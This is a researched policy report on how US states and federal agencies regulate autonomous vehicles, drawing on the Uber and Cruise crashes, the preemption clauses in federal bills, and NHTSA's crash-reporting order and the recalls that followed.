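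Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, had invited Uber. "Arizona welcomes Uber self-driving cars with open arms and wide open roads," he said, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Uber takes self-driving cars to Arizona after California demands permit*. Ducey's 2015 order let companies test without applying to anyone. Its only operating condition was that someone inside or outside the car could direct it if necessary. By March 2018, about half of Uber's 200 self-driving cars were in Arizona, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Arizona governor suspends Uber's ability to test self-driving cars*.

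On the evening of March 18, one of these cars was driving itself in Tempe at 45 miles per hour when Elaine Herzberg, 49, began walking her bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot write rules, reconstructed the events in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

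The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet away. Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks, and the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time the label changed, it discarded its record of her movement, so it could not predict her path. It detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. By then, avoiding her would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed the system to use, so the software delayed braking for a second, then sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gently. The car hit her at 39 miles per hour.

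Uber was relying on the operator to brake in an emergency. She had spent about a third of the time the car was moving looking down towards her phone, and she looked up about a second before the impact. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk with that braking switched on. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three.

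The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's weak safety culture, Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs, and the Arizona transportation department's "insufficient oversight". Investigators learned that Arizona agencies had collected no safety information from the companies, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves. Most were minor, and in 33 another vehicle had hit the Uber.

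Eight days after the crash, Ducey suspended Uber's testing in the state, although the company had already stopped testing in every city. He called the crash "an unquestionable failure" in a letter to Uber's chief executive (Fortune (2018)). The suspension applied to Uber alone. When the NTSB reported in November 2019, any other company could still test in Arizona as Uber had. The board urged the state to require applications and have experts review them.

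A permit requirement might not have saved Herzberg. California's permit system had not kept Uber off the road, since the company was also testing in San Francisco by March 2018. California required training for test drivers and prior testing in controlled conditions, but nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that state officials would have examined the braking software.

Pennsylvania responded to the crash by publishing testing guidance that July. Its transportation department told the NTSB that the way Uber had tested in Tempe strongly influenced the guidance. Companies that applied had to explain how they would deal with inattentive operators. Above 25 miles per hour, they needed either a second person in the front or extra training for the one operator. Applying was voluntary, but all six companies testing in the state did so, and the department made each of them supply more information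 before approving it. When Uber returned to Pittsburgh's roads in December 2018, it drove at up to 25 miles per hour with two operators. That was more than Pennsylvania asked for, so the crash itself probably changed Uber's practices more than the guidance did.

### San Francisco, October 2023

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had all the permits that Uber had avoided. San Francisco had asked the utilities commission to require safety conditions before allowing the service to expand, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023). The commission approved an expansion anyway in August 2023. The next day, as many as ten Cruise cars caused a traffic jam. Just over a week after the approval, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its active fleet while the department investigated recent incidents.

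On the night of October 2, a human driver hit a woman in a crosswalk near Fifth and Market streets and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked hard but ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour. Carscoops reported that the software had mistaken the impact for a side collision, after which it can be reasonable to pull out of traffic.

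Cruise met with DMV and highway patrol officials the next day. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the video the DMV saw ended at the first stop, and Cruise did not mention any further movement. The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency, which Bloomberg News identified as NHTSA. The DMV asked Cruise for the full video and received it on October 13.

Cruise disputed this, saying it had shown the DMV the complete video several times, according to The Robot Report. It then hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm found that Cruise had played or tried to play the full 45-second video but that nobody pointed out the dragging, even though connection problems had kept regulators from seeing it, as Cruise acknowledged in its own summary. "Cruise employees remained silent," the firm wrote, according to OPB's *GM's driverless car company Cruise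 is under investigation by several agencies* (2024). Some employees already knew that the car had dragged the pedestrian. The lawyers concluded that the company had not meant to deceive anyone and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward officials, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Cruise paid for the investigation, so its finding on intent deserves some caution.

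On October 24 the DMV immediately suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) explained that Cruise kept its permit for testing with a safety driver. The DMV's main reasons were that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Arizona did not require a permit at the time, so it could not have suspended one if a company had misled the state.

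The DMV's order covered only California, but Cruise stopped its driverless service in every city two days later. The company replaced its management, and the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission opened investigations. Cruise also faced a state fine of up to $1.5 million and offered to pay $75,000 (Fortune (2024)). It later received a federal penalty over its crash reports. In December 2024, GM stopped funding the robotaxi business.

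Cruise's cars had passed through every permit stage with this fault undetected. A test fleet is very unlikely to meet a pedestrian thrown under its wheels by another car, so more test miles would probably not have exposed the fault either. The permit helped after the crash because the state could suspend it. Even then, the suspension came 22 days after the crash, and the DMV depended on a federal agency to learn what had happened.

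### Texas and the companies that went there

In 2017 Texas, unlike California, let companies operate automated vehicles without a state permit, as long as the cars could obey traffic law and carried insurance and a recording device. It also barred cities from regulating them. A 2025 law requires companies to get state authorization before they run a driverless commercial service. They qualify mainly by signing statements about their vehicles, and the state can suspend them if the cars endanger the public. Texas therefore now has some of California's power to stop a fleet, but little of its power to examine one before it starts operating.

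Tesla began its Cybercab service in Austin in September 2026, while NHTSA was starting to audit the car's compliance with federal standards. California would have required Tesla to complete test miles, submit a safety case and wait through a public notice period first. But California accepts a manufacturer's own certification that its cars meet federal standards, so its permit process might not have caught the problem NHTSA is investigating. It is also unclear whether Tesla chose Austin because of Texas law, since its headquarters and a large factory are there.

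Driverless trucks are a clearer case of companies testing where the rules allow. Aurora, which has its headquarters in Pittsburgh and a large office in Silicon Valley, tested its trucks in Texas while California still banned them, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*. Aurora welcomed California's new rules in April.

### Cities without a permit of their own

San Francisco has had driverless cars for years but cannot license them. In 2023 the city complained that no agency collected data on cars that blocked its streets, and the DMV's 2026 rules now require companies to report when a car gets stuck. But Waymo's cars caused traffic jams on July 4, 2026, and others malfunctioned in a power outage. Later in July the mayor, Daniel Lurie, who had promoted Waymo as good for the city, backed a bill in Congress by Representative Kevin Mullin to control automated vehicles,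 particularly around emergency crews (DiFeliciantonio 2026, *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*). The rule on emergency no-go areas had taken effect only three days before the July 4 jams, so the jams are poor evidence of whether the rule works.

In Minneapolis, the city council voted to require a human safety monitor in every self-driving taxi. The mayor vetoed the measure, and in October the council failed to override the veto (Aued 2026, *Tuesday's Headlines Do the Robot*).

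The District of Columbia, which writes its own vehicle laws, may go further than any state. Charles Allen, who chairs the council's transportation committee, released a revised bill in November that would limit each operator to 200 driverless vehicles and the whole city to 800. An earlier version let the transportation department raise the limit, but under the revised bill only a new law could do so. Rogers (2026), in *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize*, estimated that at least a third of an operator's cars would be off the road at any moment for charging, cleaning and repairs.

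The District's limit would bind Waymo because, unlike the federal exemption cap, it would apply to cars that meet every federal standard. At 50,000 miles a year each, 800 cars would drive 40 million miles. At the national death rate for human drivers, they would be expected to kill about one person every two years, and at five times that rate, between two and three people a year. The limit would also hold back a fleet that was safer than human drivers, as the federal cap does.

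The bill would also let the city order an operator to stop immediately if it posed an imminent threat, and would require companies to report serious crashes within 12 hours. Before applying for a commercial permit, companies would need 90 days and 75,000 miles of driverless testing in the District. But an application would pass automatically if officials missed their deadline, the same weakness critics attacked in the House bill with the 90,000 cap. Paid service is unlikely before 2028 even if the council passes the bill this year.

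### Lower risk, or the same risk elsewhere?

A permit lowers national risk only if the cars end up driving less in total or driving more safely. The record of four states is mixed:

| State | Permission needed | Who went there | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | None for testing with a person aboard | Uber, after leaving California in 2016 | Fatal crash in 2018; the state suspended Uber but kept its rules |
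| California | Three DMV permits, plus one to charge fares | Waymo, Cruise and dozens of companies testing with drivers | Cruise dragged a pedestrian in 2023; the state suspended it and it stopped nationwide |
| Pennsylvania | Voluntary permit since July 2018 | Six companies, including Uber | Uber resumed testing more slowly, with two operators |
| Texas | No permit until the 2025 law, then an authorization | Aurora's trucks, Tesla's Cybercab | Federal audit of the Cybercab |

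Uber in 2016 is the best example of a permit requirement that moved a fleet without stopping it. The cars went to a state with weaker oversight, where one of them killed someone. But California still attracted many companies despite its strict rules. In January 2019, 62 companies had permits to test there with a driver. In July 2025, the Congressional Research Service found that driverless taxi and ride-hailing services were running in only four states: Arizona, California, Georgia and Texas. San Francisco is a large market near many of the companies' engineers, so California could probably be stricter than a smaller state could without driving companies away.

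The Cruise case is the best evidence that permits reduce risk. After California's DMV suspended its permits, Cruise could legally have kept its driverless cars running in Texas and Arizona, but it stopped them there too. The suspension was not the only reason, since a federal investigation and bad publicity would have hurt Cruise in any case. But the suspension took the company out of its most important city and showed publicly that a regulator did not trust it.

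Permits seem to have lowered risk mainly because states could withdraw them. The evidence that they keep dangerous cars off the road in the first place is weak, since Cruise passed every check. California's compulsory safety case may improve the screening, but it is too new to judge. States with no permit can still order a company to stop, as Arizona did, but they have less information and fewer ways to punish a company that hides information.

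The NTSB noted in 2019 that nobody had comprehensively studied whether state rules improve safety. Waymo now runs in San Francisco, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta under different rules, so researchers could compare its crashes per mile in each city with those of human drivers on the same streets. If Waymo does equally well everywhere, the permit conditions probably do not change how a careful company drives. The conditions might still keep out careless companies, but researchers could check this only if states published which applications they refused or sent back and what the companies changed as a result.

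Now that California has lifted its ban on driverless trucks, researchers could test whether strict state rules mostly move fleets to other states. If driverless truck miles rise in California and fall in Texas while the national total stays on its earlier trend, the ban had mainly kept the trucks in other states. If the total jumps, the ban had been limiting how many miles driverless trucks drove nationwide. Researchers would need mileage figures for each state, which California's new rules require companies to report, and they would need the same from Texas.

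## What the preemption clauses would take from the states

California could suspend Cruise in 2023 because federal law left the state free to judge how driverless cars drove. Since 2017 Congress has considered several clauses that would have narrowed that freedom. How much the states lost would have depended on a few words in each clause, some of them vague enough that courts would have had to interpret them.

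### The rule in force

The Safety Act's preemption clause, section 30103(b) of title 49 of the U.S. Code (*Relationship to other laws*), applies only while a federal safety standard "is in effect". Any state standard for the "same aspect of performance" must then be identical to the federal one. If a federal standard sets the distance in which a car must stop, a state cannot require a shorter one, except for vehicles it buys for its own use.

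Under section 30103(e), a savings clause, a manufacturer that complies with a federal standard can still be liable at common law, the judge-made law under which injured people sue over negligence and defective products. This is in tension with the preemption clause, because a jury that finds a car defective for lacking some device in effect orders manufacturers to install it. The Supreme Court set the boundary between them in two cases about equipment.

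*Geier v. American Honda* (2000) arose after Alexis Geier hit a tree in a 1987 Honda Accord that had seat belts but no airbag. She sued Honda for leaving the airbag out. Federal rules required airbags or other automatic restraints in only a tenth of that year's cars, with the share rising later. The Court held that the preemption clause did not itself bar the suit, since the savings clause assumes that some such suits will go ahead. It still ruled for Honda, five to four, because the Department of Transportation had deliberately chosen a gradual start and a mix of devices, and a duty to put airbags in every car would have defeated that plan.

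*Williamson v. Mazda* (2011) concerned a passenger who died in the inner rear seat of a 1993 minivan, wearing only a lap belt. Federal rules let manufacturers choose between a lap belt and a lap-and-shoulder belt for that seat. The Court unanimously let the family sue, because officials had allowed the choice mainly to save money and did not particularly want a variety of belts. A federal rule that permits a design therefore protects the manufacturer from a lawsuit only if keeping that choice open was an important purpose of the rule. The Court agreed with the federal government's account of its own rule both in this case and in *Geier v. American Honda*, where the Justice Department set out that account in a brief. NHTSA's opinion would probably carry weight in a dispute over driverless cars too.

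No federal standard covers how an automated driving system drives, so California's driving requirements have no federal standard to conflict with. The Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to truck brakes in *Freightliner v. Myrick* (1995). A lower court had struck down the federal braking requirement, and truck makers argued that the lack of a federal standard shielded them from lawsuits over missing antilock brakes, but the justices unanimously disagreed. A federal agency can sometimes displace state law by deciding that a subject should have no rule, but NHTSA has not decided this about driving and has been trying to write a standard since 2020.

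### The House and Senate clauses of 2017

For automated vehicles, the U.S. House's *SELF DRIVE Act* (2017) would have dropped the condition that a federal standard be in effect before state law is preempted. States could have regulated the vehicles' "design, construction, or performance" only through laws identical to a federal standard. Since there was no federal driving standard, every state rule on how the cars performed would have been preempted.

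The bill let states keep regulating a list of subjects, from registration and licensing to traffic, unless a law was an "unreasonable restriction" on the cars' design, construction or performance. Route Fifty's *The Murky Preemption Provisions in the Senate's Self-Driving Vehicle Bill* (2017) reports that the smart cities director of the advocacy group Transportation for America singled out "performance" and "unreasonable restriction" as the troublesome terms. The Senate bill used the same terms at that point. A deployment permit, for example, is hard to classify because it is a license, but the state grants it based on how the car performs.

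The House bill was more generous to plaintiffs than existing law, with a savings clause providing that nothing in the section would "preempt common law claims". The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *SELF DRIVE Act to Face House Floor Vote*, which supported the bill's preemption of state rules, objected that this arguably strengthened injury suits. The clause probably would not have undone *Geier*, though, because Geier lost when her claim conflicted with a federal standard, and the clause covered only the preemption section.

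The Senate committee replaced the House wording with a clause tied to paperwork. In the U.S. Senate's *AV START Act* (2017), manufacturers had to file safety evaluation reports on nine subjects:

- system safety
- data recording
- cybersecurity
- how the car communicates with people
- protection of occupants in a crash
- the system's capabilities
- its behavior after a crash
- its handling of traffic law
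- the conditions in which it can drive

The clause would have barred states from regulating design, construction or performance "with respect to any of" these nine subjects. Robohub's *The Senate's automated driving bill could squash state authority* called it "breathtakingly broad", and it is hard to think of a safety rule that falls outside all nine. The committee's text also had no list protecting state powers over licensing or traffic.

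Eno Center for Transportation's *Comparative Print of Text of S. 1885, AV START Act* (2018) shows that the ban on state rules would have ended for each subject once a federal standard on it took effect. The states would have gained nothing, because the existing preemption clause would then have required their standards to match the federal ones. Before a standard existed, the only federal requirement on a subject would often have been that the company submit its own report, and the bill would have barred officials from holding back a car because of what they found in that report.

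By December 2018 the sponsors had made substantial concessions. Their last draft exempted state traffic laws and laws on the "operation of motor vehicles" from preemption. It also stopped making the savings clause for lawsuits "subject to" the preemption clause, wording a company could have used to argue that preemption took priority. And it would have voided agreements to arbitrate claims over death or injury until a federal standard covered the part of the car's performance at issue. Critics had wanted a permanent ban on forced arbitration, but this temporary one would have applied while passengers had no federal standard to rely on.

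### The 2026 clause

The House text of the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 bars any state law that "prohibits in whole or in part" a manufacturer from making, selling or introducing an automated vehicle into interstate commerce, provided the manufacturer has developed a safety case. It does not bar all state rules on performance. It also bars states from requiring companies to report crashes that the new federal database would cover. The bill has no weight limit and so covers heavy trucks, whereas the 2017 bills applied only to vehicles of 10,000 pounds or less.

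A state could still enforce a requirement identical to the federal ones. California could require a safety case with the same contents, but it could not keep making companies wait for its approval. The bill gives NHTSA, but not the states, the right to ask for a safety case, so a state might have to accept that a qualifying one exists without reading it. State officials who thought a safety case inadequate could argue in court that it did not meet the bill's requirements and so did not protect the company from state law. The bill does not specify who decides whether a safety case meets those requirements.

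The bill's list of preserved state powers adds general consumer protection and environmental law to the 2017 House list but leaves out licensing, law enforcement and crash investigations. Gus Bilirakis, the Florida Republican who chaired the subcommittee, offered a replacement text dated two days before the February vote. That text, the U.S. House's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (2026), added state authority over how vehicles operate, but only where that authority is "unrelated to the design, construction, or performance" of the driving system. This would protect a rule on where robotaxis may stop for passengers, but it might not protect an order to take a robotaxi off the road because it drives badly.

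Under the savings clause for lawsuits, companies that comply with the safety case and crash reporting requirements would still be liable at common law. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety called the savings clause in the January draft "extremely ambiguous" and feared that it threatened negligence and product liability claims. The claim most at risk is probably one over missing controls. The bill provides that no federal standard may require a brake pedal in a car whose passengers can order a safe stop. If a passenger sued because a robotaxi had no brake pedal, the manufacturer would cite *Geier* and argue that Congress wanted companies to be free to leave pedals out, while the passenger would cite *Williamson* and argue that Congress had merely stopped requiring them. The bill doesn't settle this question, so judges would have to.

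### Would California's suspension of Cruise have been lawful?

California based its order against Cruise on findings that the cars were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information. The bills would have affected the two findings differently.

Both findings could stand under existing law. The preemption clause does not apply because no federal standard governs what a driverless car should do after it hits a person.

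Under the 2017 House bill, Cruise could have argued that the state was regulating "performance" without an identical federal standard when it judged how Cruise's software drove. The state would have replied that it was using its licensing power, which the bill preserved. A court would have had to decide whether stopping a whole driverless service was an "unreasonable restriction", and perhaps whether that phrase limited every state power on the bill's list or only the last, traffic. The fact that a Cruise car had just dragged a woman about 20 feet would have helped the state's case. The state could more easily have defended its finding of misrepresentation, because a duty to be honest with officials does not concern how a car performs. But that duty came with the permit, so a court that struck down the permit might have ended the duty too.

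The Senate committee's text would have been the worst for California. Its definition of system safety included avoiding "unreasonable risks to safety", which is nearly the test the California DMV applied to Cruise. It also did not reserve licensing to the states. The December 2018 draft would have given California a much better argument, because suspending a permit to run cars on public roads looks like a rule about operating them.

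The 2026 bill is the hardest to apply, even assuming that Cruise had developed a safety case. Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* notes that the clause covers making, selling and introducing vehicles, which may leave states the power to revoke an existing operating license. On that reading, California could have stopped Cruise's cars because they were already on the road. Cruise could have answered that a robotaxi company introduces its cars by running them, so a ban on running them is a prohibition "in part". The state might also have had no power to refuse any cars that Cruise wanted to add after the suspension, because each would have been a new introduction.

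Sidley's reading also has a practical problem. The clause seems clearly to bar a state from refusing a first permit to a company with a safety case, and if a state cannot require a permit, it has none to suspend. California might have to rely on its power over vehicle registration, which the bill preserves. The state used that power in 2016 to revoke the registrations of Uber's test cars, but those cars lacked a permit that state law required. A company would object that the state was using registration to get around the ban.

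The bar on state crash reporting might have mattered more than the wording on permits. Cruise's crash would have counted as a covered crash, since the system was engaged and the car struck a pedestrian. If the DMV's demand for the full video counted as a requirement to report information about the crash, the state could not have made it. Cruise would instead have sent NHTSA a summary without video within 30 days, by November 1. In fact, California had obtained the video and suspended the permits by then. State officials could still have learned of the dragging from NHTSA, as they did, or from the police. But if Cruise had no duty to tell them anything, they would have had a weaker basis for accusing it of misleading them.

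| Law | Suspension because the cars were unsafe | Suspension for misleading officials |
|---|---|---|
| Existing law | Lawful | Lawful |
| House bill, 2017 | Depends on "performance" and "unreasonable restriction" | Probably lawful if the permit survived |
| Senate committee text, 2017 | Probably unlawful | Unclear |
| Senate draft, December 2018 | Probably lawful | Probably lawful |
| SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 | Possibly lawful for cars already in use | Unclear, because of the bar on state crash reports |

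### Displacing the states before a standard exists

Michael Brooks and other critics object that the 2026 bill would displace state rules on how the cars perform before the federal government has any of its own. The privacy group EPIC made a similar complaint about the 2017 bill in *House Releases Text of Automated Vehicle Bill, Preempts State Action*, expecting the bill to block state privacy rules as well as safety rules. Preemption was also among the concerns when the subcommittee voted in February 2026. Dingell, who had released the draft with Latta in January, withdrew her sponsorship but still expected a bipartisan law eventually, according to Smart Cities Dive (2026).

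The preemption clauses would take away the states' power to refuse a car in advance because of how it drives. NHTSA could still order recalls, police could still enforce traffic law, and injured people could still sue. But all of these work mainly after something has gone wrong, and Brooks described the recall power as often "incredibly slow".

Supporters of preemption reply that federal standards are coming. The 2026 bill would require one by September 2027, but that standard would only make companies write a safety case and would not set a level of driving performance. Sidley doubts that the standard would meet the Safety Act's requirement for objective terms, which courts enforce strictly. Reasonable engineers could disagree about whether a car responds "appropriately" or gives "sufficient" warning, the terms used in the bill. If NHTSA missed the deadline, it would only have to explain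 why to Congress, and the limits on the states would still apply.

NHTSA began the rulemaking for a federal standard on driving performance in March 2026. The planned first step was a request for comment, which comes before a proposed rule. Morrison, the agency's head, aims to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029, Claims Journal reported, but the SAE consortium gathering data for the agency would not finish until some months later. To keep to his schedule, officials would have to rely on the consortium's early results.

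The United Nations is further ahead, with a global regulation on automated driving that the United States voted for in June 2026. The draft that NHTSA put out for comment covered how the system drives and interacts with its users, how the manufacturer manages safety and tests the car, the safety case, and monitoring after the car goes on sale. Under the 1998 agreement behind these regulations, a country that votes yes must put the text through its own rulemaking process but does not have to adopt it. The vote itself does not displace state law, because only a standard that NHTSA issues under the Safety Act can do that.

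The reply also weakens the case for a new clause. If NHTSA issues a driving standard by 2029, section 30103(b) will require state standards on the same aspects of performance to match it, without a new law. The new clause would matter most before then, while companies are trying to expand and no federal driving standard exists. Companies do have a reason to want more than section 30103(b), which covers only "standards" on the "same aspect of performance" and might leave much of a state's permit system in place. But that is a reason to preempt permits once a federal standard exists, and Congress could write a clause that takes effect with the standard.

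### What would settle the dispute

Congress could remove most of the legal uncertainty with one sentence allowing states to suspend automated vehicles from their roads for unsafe driving or for misleading officials. Companies that mainly object to 50 different sets of conditions for entering a market should be able to accept that sentence. Opposing it would show that they also want to limit the states' power to stop a fleet, which is the part of state regulation with the best evidence behind it. Without such a sentence, the first suspension after a preemption law passed would probably go to court, where an early decision on whether to block the order could matter more than the final ruling.

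The disagreement about standards depends on NHTSA's progress. If the agency proposes a rule in 2027 with tests that manufacturers could run, such as stopping for pedestrians and responding to emergency vehicles, a final standard by early 2029 would be plausible. The period without a federal rule would then be short, and Brooks's objection would be much weaker. If by the end of 2027 the agency has only asked for comments, as it did in 2020, a clause that took effect at once would leave nobody with the power to set driving requirements for several more years. Each proposed test will also show which state requirements the existing clause would displace, and therefore how much a new clause would add.

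## What the crash reporting order revealed and changed

The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would stop states from requiring their own crash reports, so officials would rely on the reports that companies send to the federal government. NHTSA's Standing General Order has required those reports since 2021, for both automated driving and Level 2 driver assistance.

### Who must report, and when

The Safety Act already let NHTSA require "any person to file reports or answers to specific questions", so the agency could issue the order without a new law or regulation. Its *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) used that investigative power to put the same questions to much of the industry at once.

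Some carmakers were already filing early warning reports every quarter, but these were of little use for monitoring automated driving. According to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, the reports do not show whether a car had an automated system, and a manufacturer has to report a death only if someone alleges a defect.

The order binds only the companies that NHTSA has named and served. According to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), there were 106 of them in May 2026, including carmakers, robotaxi and truck developers, and suppliers such as Bosch and Nvidia. People who own or drive the cars have no duty to report.

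NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the version now in force, gives companies five days to report a crash on a public road if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or other vulnerable road user. If the car had an automated driving system, the same deadline applies when any vehicle needed a tow. Companies report less serious crashes of automated cars by the 15th of the following month if the expected damage exceeds $1,000, or if the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved.

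A crash is reportable if the system was engaged at any moment from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. The window is long because a driver who sees a crash coming often grabs the wheel, which switches the system off before the impact. At 70 miles per hour a car covers more than half a mile in 30 seconds, so some reports will concern crashes that the automation did not cause. NHTSA asks for them so that a company cannot leave out a crash because the system switched off just before impact.

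The deadline runs from the day the company receives "notice" of the crash, which can come from the car's data, a customer, a lawsuit or a news story. The company must report even if it has not checked the facts or disputes them. It can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day for a late, incomplete or untruthful report, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

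### What the 2025 amendment changed

NHTSA rewrote the order in April 2025, and the changes took effect on June 16.

| | Before June 2025 | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, or a vulnerable road user | One day, with an update within ten days | Five days |
| Airbag deployment | Five days | Five days |
| Tow-away | Five days, for automated driving and Level 2 | Five days, for automated driving only |
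| Minor crashes of automated cars | Monthly, all of them | Monthly, above $1,000 of damage, or if the car hit something or crashed alone |
| Months with no crashes | Report required | No report |
| Several companies involved in one crash | Each reports | One reports, unless another has different information |

NHTSA said it dropped the one-day deadline because companies had to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while the agency often did not follow up for several days. It also said companies tended to call it directly about the worst crashes. The agency estimates that reporting now takes the industry 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319, though part of the drop comes from better estimates. The current total averages about a month of one person's time per year at each of about 110 companies.

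Auto Innovators, the trade group for most large carmakers, thinks this estimate is too low because its members have to review every crash they hear about to see whether it is reportable. It noted that manufacturers sent NHTSA an average of 18,000 injury, death and property damage claims and notices a year under the early warning rules between 2018 and 2022. Most of those would never become reports under the order, but manufacturers still have to check them.

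The longer deadline probably did little harm to NHTSA's oversight, if the agency's account of its own slow follow-up is right. The damage threshold is a more serious problem because it excludes many crashes in which another vehicle hit a stationary robotaxi. NHTSA considers these minor crashes less likely to provide useful information, but a robotaxi that brakes for no good reason also tends to get hit from behind. If the damage is small and nobody is hurt, the company no longer has to report the crash, so NHTSA could take longer to notice a pattern of needless braking. NHTSA acknowledged that a stationary car can contribute to a crash and replied that it still receives reports of the more severe cases.

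Critics objected to the gaps that the amendment left in place as much as to its cuts. In the spring of 2026 NHTSA asked for comments on keeping the order for three more years and received fourteen, most of them in favor. Commenters also proposed adding near misses, mileage and independent checks on the reports, and NHTSA rejected all three. It calls the order an "early-warning mechanism" for showing investigators which crashes deserve a closer look. The critics want a public record of how safe the cars are, which takes much more data.

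### From a report to a recall

Between June 16 and the end of 2025, NHTSA received reports of 517 crashes involving automated driving and 787 involving Level 2 systems. NHTSA wrote in July 2026 that its contacts with companies since the amendment had contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls. It did not name the investigations or recalls, so nobody outside the agency can check how much the crash reports contributed to each.

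Some earlier cases are easier to follow because the companies had to file dated accounts of them. A typical case starts when a report leads NHTSA to call the company. If the answers worry its staff, the agency opens a preliminary evaluation and sends formal questions. The company can then file a recall, or NHTSA can press for one, investigate further or drop the matter.

The order worked fastest in Zoox's hard-braking recall. On April 24, 2024, a Zoox test car in Las Vegas braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside it, and a motorcycle hit it from behind. Four days later in San Francisco, another test car braked for a collision that was not going to happen, and a second motorcycle hit it. Zoox reported each crash the next day and put a temporary fix in place at the same time (Zoox, 2025). NHTSA opened an investigation on May 10, 16 days after the first crash, and its records list a review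 of reports filed under the order as the reason.

Zoox updated the software in its test cars in July and in its driverless robotaxis in November, but told NHTSA that neither problem was a safety defect because both were rare and not severe. NHTSA evidently disagreed, and in March 2025 Zoox filed a recall "in light of NHTSA's position" for the software it had already replaced.

The investigation also found a crash that the order did not cover. NHTSA asked Zoox for data on hard braking and concluded that the cars had contributed to four collisions, three of them with injuries (*Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles*, 2025). Zoox had reported three of the four, and the other was not reportable.

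Waymo's problem with gates and chains took much longer to surface. Its cars hit chains across driveways, gates and similar barriers seven times between December 2022 and April 2024, without injuring anyone. In May 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into 22 incidents, 17 of them collisions. According to NHTSA's *Unexpected ADS behavior* (2024), the agency learned of the collisions from reports filed under the order, and of other cases, such as driving in the opposing lane, from public sources.

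Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) states that the company had already identified the barrier problem and was working on it when NHTSA stepped in. Waymo released the final update on November 7, 2024, and had installed it in every car by December 26. Nine more such collisions came to light, the last on December 11. Waymo filed the recall for 1,212 vehicles in May 2025, more than four months after finishing the repair. NHTSA closed the investigation that July without further action, citing two recalls and its own analysis, according to Reuters' *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025). By then the agency had gathered 367 reports, including 109 of crashes, one of which caused an injury (*Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*).

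It is hard to know whether the investigation sped up Waymo's work. The company had a reason to say the fix was already under way, and nearly two years passed between the first of these collisions and the final update. But Waymo had its own reasons to stop its cars from driving into gates.

In another case, Zoox clearly did not need the order to make it act. On April 8, 2025, an empty robotaxi in Las Vegas collided with a car that had been edging out of a driveway and then stopped. Zoox halted all its driverless cars the same day. Within three days it had found the cause, a prediction error at speeds above 40 miles per hour, and was testing new software. It reported the crash to NHTSA on April 13, when the five-day limit ran out, and finished updating the fleet on April 17. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) followed on May 1. The company handled another crash that May in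 much the same way, except that it met NHTSA several times while still checking the repair, according to Zoox (2025).

All of these recalls predate the June 2025 amendment, so none is among the seven that NHTSA credits to its follow-up since then. In each case the company had changed its software before it filed the recall. In a traditional recall, by contrast, the filing starts the repair, because the cars belong to thousands of people who have to bring them in. For a fleet that the company owns and updates remotely, the recall is mostly a public record of what went wrong, which competitors can use to check their own cars for the same fault.

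### What the order did not catch

Some of the most worrying behavior involves no collision, so the order does not cover it. In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating Waymo cars that drove around stopped school buses. The agency's file, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), gives media reports as the source.

Waymo recalled the software that December. The company had designed the cars to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a car that had stopped for a school bus could detect that it was in the way and set off again while the bus's lights were still flashing. A crash report might have revealed this only after a car had hit a child.

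Zoox's smoke recall of July 2026 also began without a crash. An empty robotaxi drove into the scene of a fire, braked hard and had to back out with remote help. Zoox told NHTSA five days later because its exemption required it to, according to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026). If the car had needed no exemption, the order would not have required Zoox to report the event.

Consumer groups and senators have asked for reports on such events from every operator. NHTSA objects that reporting near misses would add to the burden, which is a fair point about so vague a category. But passing a stopped school bus or driving into an emergency scene is easier to define and much rarer. NHTSA could require reports on a short list of events like these without asking for every hard stop.

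### Penalties for late and incomplete reports

Cruise's first reports to NHTSA on its San Francisco crash in October 2023 left out that the car had dragged the pedestrian. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay the agency $1.5 million over the omission. Two months later it admitted to the Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine. The department agreed to defer prosecution as long as the company kept to the terms.

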